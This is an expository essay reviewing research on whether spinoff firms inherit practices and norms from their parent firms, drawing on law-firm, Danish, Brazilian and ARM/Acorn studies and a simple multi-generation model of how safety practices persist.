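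Spinoffs were more likely to appoint a woman partner if their parents had had women partners for longer. They were less likely to if their parents had had women associates for longer, after allowing for the parents' record on women partners. For a 20-year-old parent, two more years with a woman partner multiply the spinoff's rate of appointing its first woman partner by about 2.4, and two more years with women associates roughly halve it. If the parent had both for half its history, the effects largely offset each other, and the spinoff's rate is about twice that of one whose parent never employed a woman lawyer.

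The result for associates is more surprising. It implies that a woman had a better chance of becoming partner if the founder's old firm had employed no women lawyers than if it had employed them only as associates. General familiarity with women lawyers can't explain this.

Phillips's explanation is that some parent firms had routines that kept women in junior jobs, and that founders copied them, often without meaning to. He takes examples from other research on law firms. Some firms let associates work part-time but still expect a future partner to bill the same number of hours. A long wait for partnership makes it harder for women to start families. However, a formal system for distributing work tends to reduce bias, even if the firm adopted it for another reason.

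A firm's written policies can conflict with its unwritten norms. For example, a generous maternity leave policy may attract women associates to a firm that then counts the leave against them when it chooses partners. A founder from such a firm could copy both the policy, believing it to be progressive, and the norm of penalizing women who use it.

However, Phillips did not observe any of these policies at the firms he studied, and he acknowledges that he did not trace the transfer of a specific routine. He infers that routines were involved from how the results differ between firms. For example, he found no clear sign that founders who had worked alongside women partners were more likely to appoint one, which suggests that the firm's ways of working mattered more than the founder's personal contacts. Personal contact did seem to matter among the 100 firms with only male founders, but Phillips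 warns that those estimates are fragile.

He also compared the number of associates per partner at each spinoff and its parent, because this ratio is closely related to how a law firm organizes its work. A parent's history of women partners had less influence on spinoffs whose ratio differed from the parent's. That fits the idea that founders take a bundle of routines with them. But the result is barely significant on a one-sided test, and he found no clear similar effect for women associates.

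Phillips then compared spinoffs with firms that had no parent in Silicon Valley, using all 421 firms founded after 1962. Spinoffs as a group were neither more nor less likely than firms without parents to appoint a woman partner. Spinoffs were more likely to do so if their parents had a history of women partners, and less likely if their parents had employed women associates for more than a quarter of their history. Spinoffs whose parents had never employed women lawyers were no different from firms without parents. This is consistent with the effect coming from the parent's particular record and not from previous experience in general.

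The direction of these results is more credible than their size. Phillips's main model estimates about 30 coefficients from 18 appointments. Its estimates imply that a spinoff whose parent had always had a woman partner would appoint one at more than 7,000 times the rate of an otherwise identical spinoff whose parent never had. No real difference could be that large, so the model is probably fitting peculiarities of a few firms. The comparison of all 421 firms uses about 50 appointments and finds a difference in the same direction, but its estimates are also implausibly large.

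Founders who favoured promoting women may have chosen to join firms that already did so. Phillips controls for this by including the proportion of women at each rank when the founder joined. Founders who had joined firms with more women partners were more likely to appoint one later, but the parent's history still mattered.

### Do junior or senior founders copy more?

Founders who had been associates followed their parent firms' record on women partners more closely than founders who had been partners did. In the model's units, the effect of the parent having women partners is 22.3 for former associates and 9.5 for former partners. Phillips argues that most associates have worked at only one firm and haven't had to consider alternatives to its routines. They also have fewer clients and less reputation, so they gain more from looking like an established firm.

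Partners often leave because they object to how their firm works. Craig Johnson, a partner at Wilson Sonsini, the leading Silicon Valley law firm, founded the Venture Law Group partly because he wanted to change how the firm organized work, chose partners and shared profits. According to press accounts that Phillips cites, clients noticed no change in how the new firm dealt with them. This fits disagreement theory, which predicts that founders reverse only the practices they objected to, although it is only one case.

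Phillips found in 2002 that spinoffs founded by name partners resembled their parents more closely than other spinoffs did in the number of associates per partner, the ratio he also used in 2005 to measure how a firm organizes its work. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that junior founders copy more. Founders of different ranks may copy different things. A name partner has helped decide how many associates to hire, while an associate may take the customs of promotion for granted. It is also possible that the difference between former associates and former partners in how they treated women is unreliable, since Phillips had only 18 appointments to divide between the two groups.

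Seniority could make a founder either more or less likely to carry over an oversight norm. Senior founders know how the old firm decided when to stop a project, and they have the authority to set up the same procedure. But they also know its drawbacks and may have argued against it. A junior founder may keep a check because he has never worked without one, yet know little about what happened after he reported a problem.

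### Comparing practices directly

Phillips had to infer firms' practices from who became a partner. *Falling Not Far from the Tree* (Feldman, Ozcan and Reichstein, 2019) uses Danish survey and register data to compare practices at new firms with those at the founders' previous employers. *Variation in organizational practices* (Feldman, Ozcan and Reichstein, 2020) describes the survey in more detail and uses it to study how much firms differ.

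In 2009, Statistics Denmark surveyed established organizations with more than 40 employees and people who had founded firms between 2001 and 2006. Of the founders, 500 had worked for one of those organizations, but missing replies reduced the sample to 91 pairs of parent and new firm. The parent's chief executive and personnel manager answered for the parent, and the founder answered for the new firm, so a founder's favorable memory of the old employer couldn't create a resemblance between the two.

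Ten questions were about practices, including how many outside sources of information the firm used, whether it preferred open communication, whether it wanted staff to follow formal procedures, and whether formal leaders had the final say. The researchers adjusted the answers for industry differences and combined them into a similarity index from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical answers).

A new firm's practices overlapped almost 10% more with its parent's than with those of other established organizations. About 70% of the comparisons with other organizations showed less similarity than the average parent and its new firm, compared with the roughly 50% we would expect if parents were no more similar than anyone else. The resemblance seems real but modest, and many new firms were closer to some organization their founders had never worked for than to their parents.

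The survey recorded both firms' practices in 2009, at least three years after the new firm started, so a parent may have changed since the founder left. Fewer than one in five of the 500 founders gave usable answers. The new firms were also more concentrated in services than their parents, so some founders had changed industry and their firms were not strictly spinoffs. We expect those founders to copy less, so the figures may understate how much true spinoffs inherit.

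*Falling Not Far from the Tree* also reports that founders were more likely to transfer practices that were valuable to a start-up, suited to its needs, clearly defined, and clearly linked to their effects. A technical test might meet all these conditions. The expectation that a manager will delay a launch when the test is late is harder to define, and a start-up short of money may see little value in it. The finding gives some reason to expect founders to keep a procedure more often than the norm that makes people follow it.

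The question about formal procedures comes closest to measuring internal controls. New firms and established organizations gave almost the same answers on average, so small new firms were not generally hostile to formality. But an average can't show whether founders from strict firms ran strict firms themselves. The question also doesn't distinguish procedures for expense claims from those for safety checks.

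Feldman and colleagues found that founders who had left over a strategic disagreement started firms that differed more from their parent companies in strategic orientation. This finding extends the evidence for disagreement theory beyond the car, chip and laser industries. They also found more variety among new firms than among established ones. They cite Baron and Hannan (2002), who found clear differences in structure and practices between young Silicon Valley technology companies, even those in the same industry with closely connected founders.

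### Safety, pay and culture

Neither Phillips nor Feldman and colleagues followed a safety check, a compliance procedure or a product recall from parent to spinoff, and neither did the main studies of cars, chips, disk drives and lasers. Chatterji's finding about medical devices comes closest, but it concerns knowledge of procedures that regulators require. These studies therefore provide no direct historical evidence on whether founders keep a safety control they are free to drop.

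Researchers could look for evidence that spinoffs inherit norms and controls where a regulator publishes injuries or recalls by company. They could check whether spinoffs of careful firms have better records than spinoffs of careless ones. The spinoffs compared would need to make similar products, because a firm that makes ladders will have more accidents than one that makes lamps, whatever its founders learned. If a parent introduced a new control in a known year, a better test would be to compare founders who left before it with those who left after.

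The individual cases on pay, such as Johnson and the managers who left Fairchild for National, mostly show founders changing what they had disliked. These cases probably overstate how often founders change pay, because people who write about a firm's origins are more likely to mention a new pay system than one the founders kept.

Researchers have recently begun to study culture more broadly. Ahn and Greve (2025), in *Cultural Spawning*, argue that founders bring elements of their old employer's culture to a new firm, but that the strength of the effect depends on the founder and the parent's culture. Ahn, in *Agreeing to Be Different*, proposes that founders from varied cultures settle their differences by adopting whatever most people already take for granted, especially if the founders have similar power. If she is right, an unusual norm is most likely to disappear when its supporters found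 a firm with people from elsewhere, even if nobody strongly objects to it.

Founders' values may also come from outside their careers. *Set in Stone*, by Li, Liu and colleagues, links a company's initial culture to its founders' cultural heritage and to the racial diversity of their birthplace. Two firms could therefore share a norm because their founders had similar upbringings.

### Why norms may be harder to inherit than know-how

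Founders can usually see the commercial purpose of technical knowledge. A car maker who has forgotten how to cast an engine block finds out when the block cracks, and then has good reason to hire someone who remembers. But if he stops inspecting brakes, he saves money immediately and may see no problems for years, so he can lose a safety norm without deciding to give it up.

A norm may also benefit people outside the firm. The driver of another car gains from a brake inspection but doesn't pay for it, so sales may give the founder no reason to keep inspecting. In Phillips's case, by contrast, the women who gained from promotion worked at the firm and could leave if they had no prospects, so promoting them might also have helped a law firm keep good lawyers. The inheritance of that norm is therefore only moderate evidence that founders keep norms that benefit strangers.

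Some norms depend on staff who stay behind. Phillips counted fewer than three founding lawyers on average at spinoffs with a single parent. A group that small can't reproduce a system in which one committee distributes work and another reviews promotions. Nor can it reproduce the role of a compliance officer whose job is to refuse requests from colleagues. A founder, such as a lending officer who leaves to start a bank, may not know how the compliance officer judged those requests, and in the new firm he is likely to both make the requests and decide on them.

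A founder may still have a commercial reason to copy the visible part of a control. Feldman and colleagues argue that new firms often adopt a former employer's practices because investors and other outsiders take them as a sign of reliability. This would encourage a founder to publish a policy and put someone in charge of it. It would give the founder much less reason to accept that person's refusal to approve a launch, since outsiders rarely learn that someone tried to stop one.

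In other ways, a norm may be easier to transfer than know-how. It needs no equipment or patents, a former employer can hardly sue over it, and founders who left together may already agree on it. The former associates in Phillips's study seem to have reproduced their old firms' treatment of women without planning to. The norms that carry over may be the ones founders never thought of as a choice, which would include harmful norms as well as safeguards.

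## Is it inheritance, or do good firms employ people who found good firms?

A firm's spinoffs can resemble it even if it taught their founders nothing. Suppose that 80% of the staff at firm A are careful, meaning they check their work before it goes out, while at firm B only 20% are. Neither firm changes anyone's habits. Ten people chosen at random leave each firm, and each starts a new firm and runs it by his own habits. On average, eight of A's spinoffs will be careful and two of B's. The genealogy would show spinoffs strongly resembling their parent firms, and Klepper's inequality would hold.

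Teaching could produce the same figures. Suppose only 20% of the people who join either firm are careful, but A trains three-quarters of the rest to be careful. Then 20% + (0.75 × 80%) = 80% of A's staff are careful, and its spinoffs are again careful four times as often as B's. Someone who looked only at the spinoffs couldn't tell whether A had hired careful people or trained them.

Whether spinoffs inherit their parents' routines or good firms simply employ people who go on to found good firms doesn't matter for predicting which spinoffs will be careful, because knowing the parent is equally informative either way. It does matter for changing what spinoffs do. If a less careful firm adopted a more careful firm's training, its later spinoffs would become more careful under inheritance, but under the other explanation the firm would have to hire different people.

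The example also assumes that founders leave at random, but careless people may dislike working at A, and careful people may dislike working at B. If these people are four times as likely to leave as their colleagues, the 20 careless people in every hundred at A will found as many firms as the 80 careful ones, and the reverse will happen at B. Half of each firm's spinoffs will then be careful, and spinoffs will no longer resemble their parents. So a researcher who doesn't know who left may miss real inheritance as well as see it where there is none.

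### Shared surroundings and leftover projects

Parent and spinoff may also be alike because they work in the same circumstances. They are often in the same city, which matters if the advantage of belonging to a successful family of firms is mostly local, as Cabral and colleagues argue for car makers. They may also sell to the same customers. A hospital that demands test records from every supplier will get them from both firms, whatever the founder learned at the parent. An investor who backs both firms may ask them for the same monthly reports. Comparing the spinoff with unrelated firms in the same city that sell to the same customers would control for much of this, but researchers rarely know who a firm's customers and investors were.

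Good firms may have better spinoffs because of the projects they leave undeveloped. Suppose a strong firm has three ideas, worth $10 million, $8 million and $6 million, and can develop only the first. A weak firm's ideas are worth $5 million, $3 million and $1 million. A founder who leaves the strong firm with its $8 million idea will do better than one who leaves the weak firm with its $3 million idea, even if both run their new firms the same way.

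Some evidence suggests that a parent's abilities affect how many employees leave to found rivals. Agarwal and colleagues found that, in the disk drive industry, firms strong in both technology and introducing new drive sizes had fewer spinoffs than firms strong in only one of them. A likely reason is that a firm that can both invent a drive and sell it leaves fewer good projects for its employees to take. Observed spinoffs would then come disproportionately from firms with a particular weakness, and their founders may have left because of it.

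### Who leaves?

The best evidence that people sort themselves before they found firms comes from research on small employers. Elfenbein, Hamilton and Zenger (2010), in *The Small Firm Effect and the Entrepreneurial Spawning of Scientists and Engineers*, asked why American scientists and engineers in small firms are far more likely than those in large firms to start their own. The gap matters because small firms account for so many founders. Foss (2008), in *Spawning*, cites a draft of the paper as reporting that about two-thirds of the ventures scientists and engineers founded between 1995 and 2001 came from firms with fewer than 100 employees.

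Elfenbein and colleagues tested four explanations and found that people who already wanted autonomy tended to choose small firms and later to found their own, so part of the effect came from a preference they had before taking the job. Ability also played a part, perhaps because small firms tie pay more closely to performance and so attract people who expect to do well. Having little to lose by leaving explained a modest part at most. Finally, founders with experience in small firms did better in the early stages, which the researchers interpret as a sign that they may have learned useful skills there.

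That conclusion is cautious, since abler founders might also have chosen small firms. The first finding would describe firm A if the trait were carefulness instead of the wish for autonomy. The study doesn't measure any practice that founders took with them, but it shows that sorting happens, probably alongside learning.

*Entrepreneurial Dynamics and the Small-Firm Effect* (Hamilton, Hincapié and Salari, 2026) uses Australian data from 2001 to 2019 to study moves in both directions between small firms and self-employment. Workers in small firms were almost three times as likely as those in large firms to become self-employed, and self-employed people were twice as likely to move to a small firm as to a large one. The moves into small firms can't result from what people learn there afterwards. They may reflect a lasting preference, though people could also have picked up skills in self-employment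 that small firms value.

The parent's condition also affects who leaves. *Employee Spinoffs and Other Entrants* (Muendler, Rauch and Tocoian, 2012) describes a model by Cabral and Wang in which only people with a talent for running a firm leave a healthy employer, while everyone tries to leave a dying one. Spinoffs of dying firms would then do worse even if they inherited no routines. This is an alternative to Phillips's suggestion that law firms whose parents had closed did badly because they inherited bad routines.

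But a troubled parent can also produce strong founders. Babina (2019) found in American census data that financial distress pushed high-wage workers into founding firms, and that these firms lasted longer, employed more people and paid better than typical start-ups. Perhaps a firm short of money still has good projects and able people, while a firm in its last year has lost most of both. Either way, founders who learned the same routines at the same company could have quite different prospects depending on whether they left in a good year or a bad one.

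### What Brazil's employment records can separate

National registers help because they cover ordinary firms and show where everyone worked before. Brazilian employers must report every employee's job and pay each year. Muendler and colleagues used these reports, which contain work histories going back to 1986, to identify firms that started between 1995 and 2001.

They defined spinoffs in two ways. In a manager spinoff, the best-paid director or manager came from an existing firm in the same industry. A workforce spinoff has at least five employees, a quarter or more of whom came from a single firm in any industry. Manager spinoffs made up 17% of the 76,497 new firms with a salaried manager, and workforce spinoffs 29% of the 331,987 new firms with at least five employees. Units that a company had deliberately split off would naturally resemble it, so the researchers tried to exclude them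 by dropping new firms that took 70% or more of an existing plant's staff, unless the new firm's legal form meant that no company could own it.

Among firms with a salaried manager, 45% of spinoffs closed within five years, compared with 55% of new firms without a parent. The table shows how much of this advantage remains under stricter comparisons.

| What the comparison allows for | Manager spinoffs: closures within five years | Workforce spinoffs: closures within five years |
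|---|---|---|
| Industry and year of entry | 9.6 points lower | 7.1 points lower |
| Also the share of staff with earlier formal jobs | 8.6 points lower | 6.6 points lower |
| Also the number of staff at the start | 6.0 points lower | 6.9 points lower |
| Also what the staff earned before, and why | 6.2 points lower | 6.3 points lower |

About two-thirds of the advantage of manager spinoffs remains after all these checks, as does nearly nine-tenths of the advantage of workforce spinoffs. So sorting by education, experience and occupation doesn't explain most of it. The checks may even be too strict, because a founder who can start with more staff may owe that to his old job. But they can't account for traits missing from the records, such as carefulness.

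For the last row, Muendler and colleagues tried to separate the person from the employer by splitting each worker's earlier pay into a part that reflects personal traits, such as education and experience, a part that everyone at the plant received, and a remainder. New firms whose staff came from high-paying plants did not last longer, as they should have if working for a good employer is what counts. Among firms with at least five employees, staff whose personal traits had earned them about 10% more are associated with a closure rate 1.2 points lower, while staff from plants that paid everyone about 10% more are associated with a rate 0.2 points higher.

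This seems to favor sorting, but the plant's part of the pay also includes any ability that its workers shared and that the records don't show. If that unrecorded ability made spinoffs successful, a high plant premium should also have predicted longer survival, so the result fits neither explanation well. Muendler and colleagues suggest that new firms may struggle when they compete with high-wage employers. A plant that pays well may also not be especially well run.

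### Colleagues who leave together

Studying lawyers gives a better view of what founders bring to a new firm besides their own ability. Campbell, Ganco and colleagues (2012), in *Who leaves, where to, and why worry?*, studied American legal services using census records that link employees to employers. Their 2009 draft, *Who Leaves, to Go Where, and Does It Matter?*, covers ten large states and excludes firms that were about to close.

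| His yearly pay | Chance that he leaves in a given year | Chance that he joins a new firm, if he leaves | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 5.8% | 16.6% | 1.0% |
| $300,000 | 3.8% | 21.8% | 0.8% |

High earners mostly stay, but those who leave are more likely than other leavers to go to a new firm. Founders are therefore not a random sample of the staff, unlike in the example of firms A and B. The figures count anyone who joins a new firm in its first year, including secretaries, so they probably understate how much founders differ from other leavers.

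Campbell and colleagues then found that, at the firms these people had left, an employee's departure to a new firm was associated with a fall of $269 in revenue per employee, or about $23,000 for an average firm of 85 people. Departures to established firms had no significant effect. If leavers took only their own ability with them, their old firm should lose about as much wherever they went. The researchers argue that founders find it easier to bring colleagues and clients along and to rebuild what they need at the new firm.

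One weakness of the revenue figure is that the researchers calculated it by adding up everyone's pay, so average pay falls automatically when a highly paid lawyer leaves. But that should happen whether he goes to a new firm or an established one, so it doesn't easily explain the difference between the two. A more serious problem, as in Phillips's study, is that the old firm may just have lost clients.

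*What Do I Take With Me?* (2016), by the same four researchers, argues that a founder matters partly because he persuades others to move with him, and that the team brings knowledge he doesn't have alone. It finds that the team's size and experience account for at least part of the link between a founder's quality and the new firm's performance. This fits the idea that a routine survives only if several people move. In Brazil, too, the top manager of a manager spinoff brought along 23% of the other staff on average.

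Spinoffs founded by teams can make it even harder to tell inheritance from sorting. Suppose three people leave firm A together, and three leave firm B, again chosen at random. If a spinoff is careful only when all three founders are, the chance is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, for A's team, and 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, for B's. A's spinoffs are then careful 64 times as often as B's, even though nobody has learned anything.

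A better test would compare two groups of founding teams from the same parent, those whose members had worked together there and those whose members had worked there just as long but in different departments. The same firm hired both groups, so differences in how firms hire could not explain the result. If only the teams that had worked together reproduce a routine that takes several people, their members probably learned it by working together.

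Rheem Semiconductor, the first spinoff of Fairchild, shows how inheritance and sorting can both occur in one departure. Gordon Moore, quoted by Campbell and colleagues, recalled that Fairchild's general manager left with a group of people he had suggested the company hire. Any habits the group shared from before Fairchild would be a case of sorting. But Moore adds that they took the manufacturing "recipes" Fairchild had developed, which they can't have brought with them when they arrived.

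### Founders who left before and after a change

The most direct way to rule out sorting is to compare founders from one parent before and after it changed a practice. Suppose a manufacturer decides in 2010 that someone outside the project team must inspect every new product before it goes on sale. Of the firms whose founders left in the five years before, 10% have such an inspection. Of those whose founders left in the five years after, 40% do. At a similar manufacturer that never adopted the rule, the figure rises from 10% to 20% over the same period, perhaps because such inspections were becoming more common everywhere. The estimate of inheritance is the difference between the two increases:

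(40 − 10) − (20 − 10) = 20 percentage points.

The researcher should count only founders who joined the manufacturer before 2010. Otherwise, sorting could explain the whole result, because a new boss may have introduced inspections and also begun to hire careful people.

Even with this restriction, the estimate may be too low. People who dislike the inspections may leave because of them, so the later founders may include unusually many objectors. Founders who left before 2010 may also hear about the rule from old colleagues and copy it, which would make the two groups look more alike.

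None of the studies of cars, chips, disk drives, lasers, law firms or Danish and Brazilian employers makes this comparison. Agarwal and colleagues measured the parent's abilities at about the time its founders left, and Phillips controlled for how many women a law firm employed when the founder joined. Both studies are partial tests, but they compare founders from different parents, so people may still have chosen their employers for reasons that nobody recorded.

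The nearest example of a suitable design addresses a different question. Babina and Howell (2018), in *Entrepreneurial Spillovers from Corporate R&D*, tested whether a company that spends more on research loses more employees to start-ups. Companies that spend more may differ in many ways, so the study used changes in federal and state tax incentives, which alter research spending for reasons that have little to do with a company's staff. They found that more research did lead to more departures, mainly from high-tech companies. The study measured how many people left, not how the start-ups worked. Its result also complicates the before-and-after test, because changing what a parent does can change who leaves.

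A regulation might provide a similar outside cause for an inspection rule. If it covers only firms above a certain size, large parents have to adopt the inspection but their small spinoffs don't. Founders who left after the regulation took effect would have learned the inspection at work, and any who kept it would have chosen to.

The main obstacle is probably the small number of spinoffs. Even Fairchild had only 24 known direct ones. If Fairchild had changed a practice halfway through, and 2 of the 12 earlier spinoffs but 6 of the 12 later ones had the new version, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about one time in five. A convincing study would need many parent firms that changed the same practice at different times, a register of who moved where, and a survey of what the firms did. The Brazilian data track moves but not practices, and the Danish survey recorded practices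 only once.

### Which resemblances are hard to explain by sorting?

No one can yet say what percentage of the resemblance between parents and spinoffs is due to learning. The Brazilian figures come closest to an estimate, but they measure how long firms last, not whether they work like their parents. Sorting is a much more plausible explanation for some practices than for others.

The hiring explanation is least plausible for knowledge that the parent itself developed. Fairchild couldn't have hired people who already knew its planar process, so a founder who used it in a new firm must have learned it at Fairchild, or from someone who had. The same goes for Rheem's recipes. Shared customers might explain why a spinoff chose to make a certain kind of circuit, but not how its engineers knew the method. Most of the resemblance in this kind of technical knowledge is probably inherited, except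 where the founders had brought the knowledge to the parent, as the Duesenberg brothers did with their engines.

Practices that any firm could adopt are harder to judge. Car makers knew they could build their own engines, and law firms knew they could promote women. Founders may have held strong views on either before they joined the parent company. Phillips's results count somewhat against pure sorting, but they rest on very few appointments. The similarity that Feldman and colleagues found in Denmark combines the effects of learning, sorting and shared circumstances, which they could not separate.

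Sorting is most plausible for traits that people have before their first job, such as caution or a willingness to contradict the boss. Employers select for these traits, and applicants look for workplaces that welcome them. Inspecting new products depends on both learned knowledge and traits like these. A founder has to learn how to run the inspection and what counts as a failure, and the parent company is an obvious place to learn it. But the founder may well have been willing to delay a sale over a bad result before taking the job there.

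Even then, the parent may have mattered. In the example, firm A taught nobody anything, but it brought a lot of careful people together, and they found out that they agreed. Three of them could then leave and start a careful firm together, while three equally careful people at separate firms like B might never have met.

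## How long does an inherited practice last, especially one that costs money?

Founders who bring a practice to a new firm may still lose it within a few years. They hire people who never saw it at the parent company, take money from investors with other priorities, and may eventually hand over to a chief executive from outside the firm. The most direct measurements of how practices decay come from established plants, so they are only a rough guide to spinoffs.

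### How quickly do firms drop a practice?

Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *Do Management Interventions Last?*, returned to a group of Indian weaving firms nine years after a randomized experiment had changed the management practices of some of their plants. Those plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, or roughly 7% a year at a steady rate, but they were still well ahead of the control plants. Because the plants that got the new practices were chosen at random, this is better evidence that a practice can last than any comparison of parents and spinoffs.

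When Bloom and colleagues asked why practices had disappeared, two of the most common answers were that managers had left and that directors had too little time. Both problems are likely in a new firm, where a founder who is busy selling and raising money can't check that everyone still follows a procedure. The practices in the experiment were meant to help the plants themselves, so a practice that mainly protects outsiders would probably fade faster.

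Quality routines in drug manufacturing are closer to a costly safety check. In *Decay, shock, and renewal*, Anand, Gray and Siemsen (2012) used inspection records from the US Food and Drug Administration to study how closely drug plants around the world kept to their quality routines. Adherence tended to slip over time, much more at some plants than at others, and inspections halted the decline.

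In the University of Illinois' *Tendency of operational routines to falter is widespread but fixable*, Anand explains that people become complacent about following steps. Customers can't see whether a medicine is consistent, and the need to develop new products can draw the company's attention away from consistency. Mergers seemed to make the decline in routines worse, perhaps because staff worried about their jobs and were unsure who was in charge. However, a weak company sometimes improved after a healthier one bought it, probably because the buyer had better quality control.

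These plants followed the routines less well over time, even though regulators required the routines and inspected the plants. A spinoff that keeps a check voluntarily has no inspector to stop such a decline, although its founders may believe in the check more strongly than a manager who is only obeying a rule. The inspection records may also overstate how well the plants followed the routines, because staff can make a special effort when they expect a visit.

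### What ARM kept from Acorn

The chip designer ARM is a well-documented case of a company that kept some of its parent's ways and replaced others. *Continuity and Change in a Spin-Off Venture* (Ferriani, Garnsey and Lorenzoni, 2012) draws on more than 30 interviews at ARM, its parent Acorn Computers, and Olivetti, the Italian company that took control of Acorn in 1985. Acorn set up ARM in 1990 as a joint venture with Apple and the chip maker VLSI Technology, so ARM isn't a spinoff in the strict sense. But it started with 12 engineers from the Acorn group that had developed its processor, so it had a better chance of preserving Acorn's routines than a lone founder would have had.

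Acorn had designed the processor in the early 1980s with a small team and very little money. The engineers chose a simple design and kept its power consumption low so the chip could use a cheap plastic package. Hermann Hauser, one of Acorn's founders, said they had not foreseen a market for portable products. Acorn's computer business then ran into trouble. In 1983 it had orders for 300,000 Electron computers, but its suppliers could deliver only 30,000, and the market had weakened by the time production caught up.

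The table summarizes what changed at ARM.

| | Acorn | ARM |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Simple designs by a small, highly skilled team | The same |
| Chip manufacturing | Left to other companies | The same |
| What it sold | Computers, to the public | Licences to use its chip designs, to chip makers |
| Research | Engineers had a free hand | Research was more focused, and customers influenced it |
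| Patents | None | Filed from early on |
| Markets | Mainly British | International from early on |
| Technical standards | Its own system, with no plan to make it a wider standard | Aimed to set a global standard |

Some of these changes came from Robin Saxby, the chief executive ARM recruited after he had spent 12 years at Motorola. He introduced yearly business plans and moved three of the engineers into sales and marketing, because he thought it was easier to teach engineers to sell than to teach salespeople the technology.

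Investors and customers changed ARM too. Apple wanted a low-power processor for the Newton, its planned handheld computer, which steered ARM away from parts for desktop machines. Texas Instruments insisted on contracts that listed everything ARM would deliver and when, and ARM applied what it learned to later deals. When Nokia complained that software for ARM's processor took up too much memory, ARM's engineers compressed common 32-bit instructions into 16 bits. A researcher who saw ARM's contracts or design methods a few years later could easily have credited Acorn with something ARM had learned from its customers.

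ARM's founders also learned from Acorn's mistakes. Tudor Brown, one of the engineers, said that Acorn "didn't pay attention to the market". Ferriani and colleagues argue that a crisis at the parent makes founders more willing to question its practices. They call the process "reimprinting", in which new influences soon after founding make lasting changes to what a firm inherited without erasing it.

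ARM may have chosen which of Acorn's practices to keep based on its new business model. Garnsey, Lorenzoni and Ferriani (2008), in *Speciation through entrepreneurial spin-off*, had already argued that Acorn's technology needed a completely new business model to reach new uses. ARM kept simple designs and outside manufacturing, which saved money and suited that model. It gave up letting engineers research whatever they liked, which had used up resources at Acorn and led to few products that sold well. Because ARM seems to have kept the practices that helped it financially, the case doesn't show what happens to a practice that founders value even though it loses money.

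The Acorn interviews began in 1986, before anyone knew how successful ARM would be, so hindsight is less likely to have shaped them than the recollections of Fairchild's founders. But the new chief executive, owners, customers and business model all arrived within a few years of each other, so we can't tell how much each contributed. ARM was also the most successful of more than 30 start-ups that came directly or indirectly from Acorn. Others may have changed just as much and failed.

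### Small firms and new colleagues

A control such as product review takes up a larger share of the staff in a small firm. Three full-time reviewers are 0.5% of a company of 600 people but a quarter of a company of 12. Founders may therefore ask one person to review products alongside other work, which can be sensible at that size. But as the firm grows, it may never restore the full review process, because most of its staff have only seen the simpler one.

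Growth also changes who teaches newcomers. ARM had about 800 employees by the end of 2001. Even if all 12 original engineers had stayed, they would have made up only 1.5% of the staff, so most people must have learned how the company worked from colleagues who had never been at Acorn. Newcomers can learn from the release schedule when to run a test, but they may work there for years before they see a test delay a launch.

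### Replacing the founders, or their model

A new chief executive doesn't necessarily end the founders' practices. Hannan and colleagues asked founders and later chief executives of young Silicon Valley companies what should tie employees to the company, how to coordinate and control their work, and how to choose whom to hire. Among the 154 companies in the analysis of failures, those that changed the founders' approach were more likely to fail by June 2001. Appointing an outsider as chief executive slowed growth in market value but made no appreciable difference to the likelihood of failure. According to an article from the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2007), the outcome depended on whether the original approach survived the change of leader.

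This doesn't show that changing the approach caused the failures. Hannan says in the Stanford Graduate School of Business article that companies often change how they manage employees to cut costs, and a company that needs to cut costs may already be in trouble.

*Labor Pains* (Baron, Hannan and Burton, 2001), from the same research project, found that changing the employment model increased staff turnover, which then hurt performance. The extra departures appeared to be concentrated among the most senior employees, who are likely to be the ones who remember why the firm introduced a check and what happened when someone ignored it. So a company might weaken a safety practice by changing something unrelated, such as how it pays or promotes people, though *Labor Pains* did not test this.

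Some practices are harder to drop than others. Hannan and colleagues repeat an example about universities, which often change textbooks but find it very difficult to replace a liberal arts curriculum with vocational training. People see the curriculum as part of what the university is, and it determines which departments get money. Similarly, a costly check should last longer if employees regard it as one of the reasons the company exists, because dropping it would anger many of them.

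### A model of several generations

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how these losses could add up when spinoffs have spinoffs of their own.

Let *p* be the share of parents that have a practice. Let *f* be the chance that one of their spinoffs keeps it, and *a* the chance that a spinoff of any other parent adopts it anyway. Finally, let *r* be the number of surviving spinoffs per parent with the practice, relative to parents without it. The share of spinoffs with the practice is then

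p′ = [p·r·f + (1 − p)·a] / [p·r + (1 − p)].

Suppose 80 of 100 parents have the practice and each parent has one surviving spinoff, so *r* is 1. If *f* is 0.7, 56 of the 80 spinoffs whose parents had the practice keep it. If *a* is 0.1, two of the other 20 adopt it, so 58 of the 100 spinoffs have the practice. These spinoffs then become the parents of the next generation, and the calculation repeats.

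| Assumptions | Parents | First generation | Second | Third | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f = 0.7, a = 0.1, r = 1 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| f = 0.7, a = 0.1, r = 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| f = 0.7, a = 0.5, r = 1 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

The second row could describe a practice so expensive that parents with it have half as many surviving spinoffs. Those 80 parents then have 40 spinoffs, 28 of which keep the practice, while the other 20 parents still have 20. The practice becomes rarer even though founders copy it as faithfully as before.

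When *r* is 1, the long-run share is

a / (1 − f + a).

In the first row this is 0.1/0.4, or 25%. If 25 firms in 100 have the practice, 30% of their spinoffs, or 7.5 firms, lose it. Among the other 75 firms' spinoffs, 10% adopt it, which is also 7.5, so the share stops changing. It would end up at 25% however common the practice was at the start.

Adoption from outside the parent firm can matter more to a practice's survival than faithful copying. If spinoffs adopt the practice only from their parents, it eventually disappears unless copying is perfect. Even if 90% of spinoffs copied their parents, the share of firms with the practice would fall from 80% to about 28% after ten generations and keep falling.

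Raising *f* from 0.7 to 0.8 lifts the long-run share to 33%, while raising *a* from 0.1 to 0.2 lifts it to 40%. But better copying (the higher *f*) gives the larger share for the first four generations, because most parents in the example start with the practice. More than half of the firms descended from Detroit's four early leaders were direct spinoffs, so the first generation or two may matter most in a young industry.

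It is hard to say how large *a* is in practice. Bloom and colleagues found that many practices spread to a firm's other plants but few spread to other firms, which suggests that *a* may be small when nobody outside the firm demands the practice. Customers or insurers could raise *a* by refusing to deal with firms that lack the practice. A law requiring the practice, whether of drug makers or AI developers, would probably raise both *a* and *f*.

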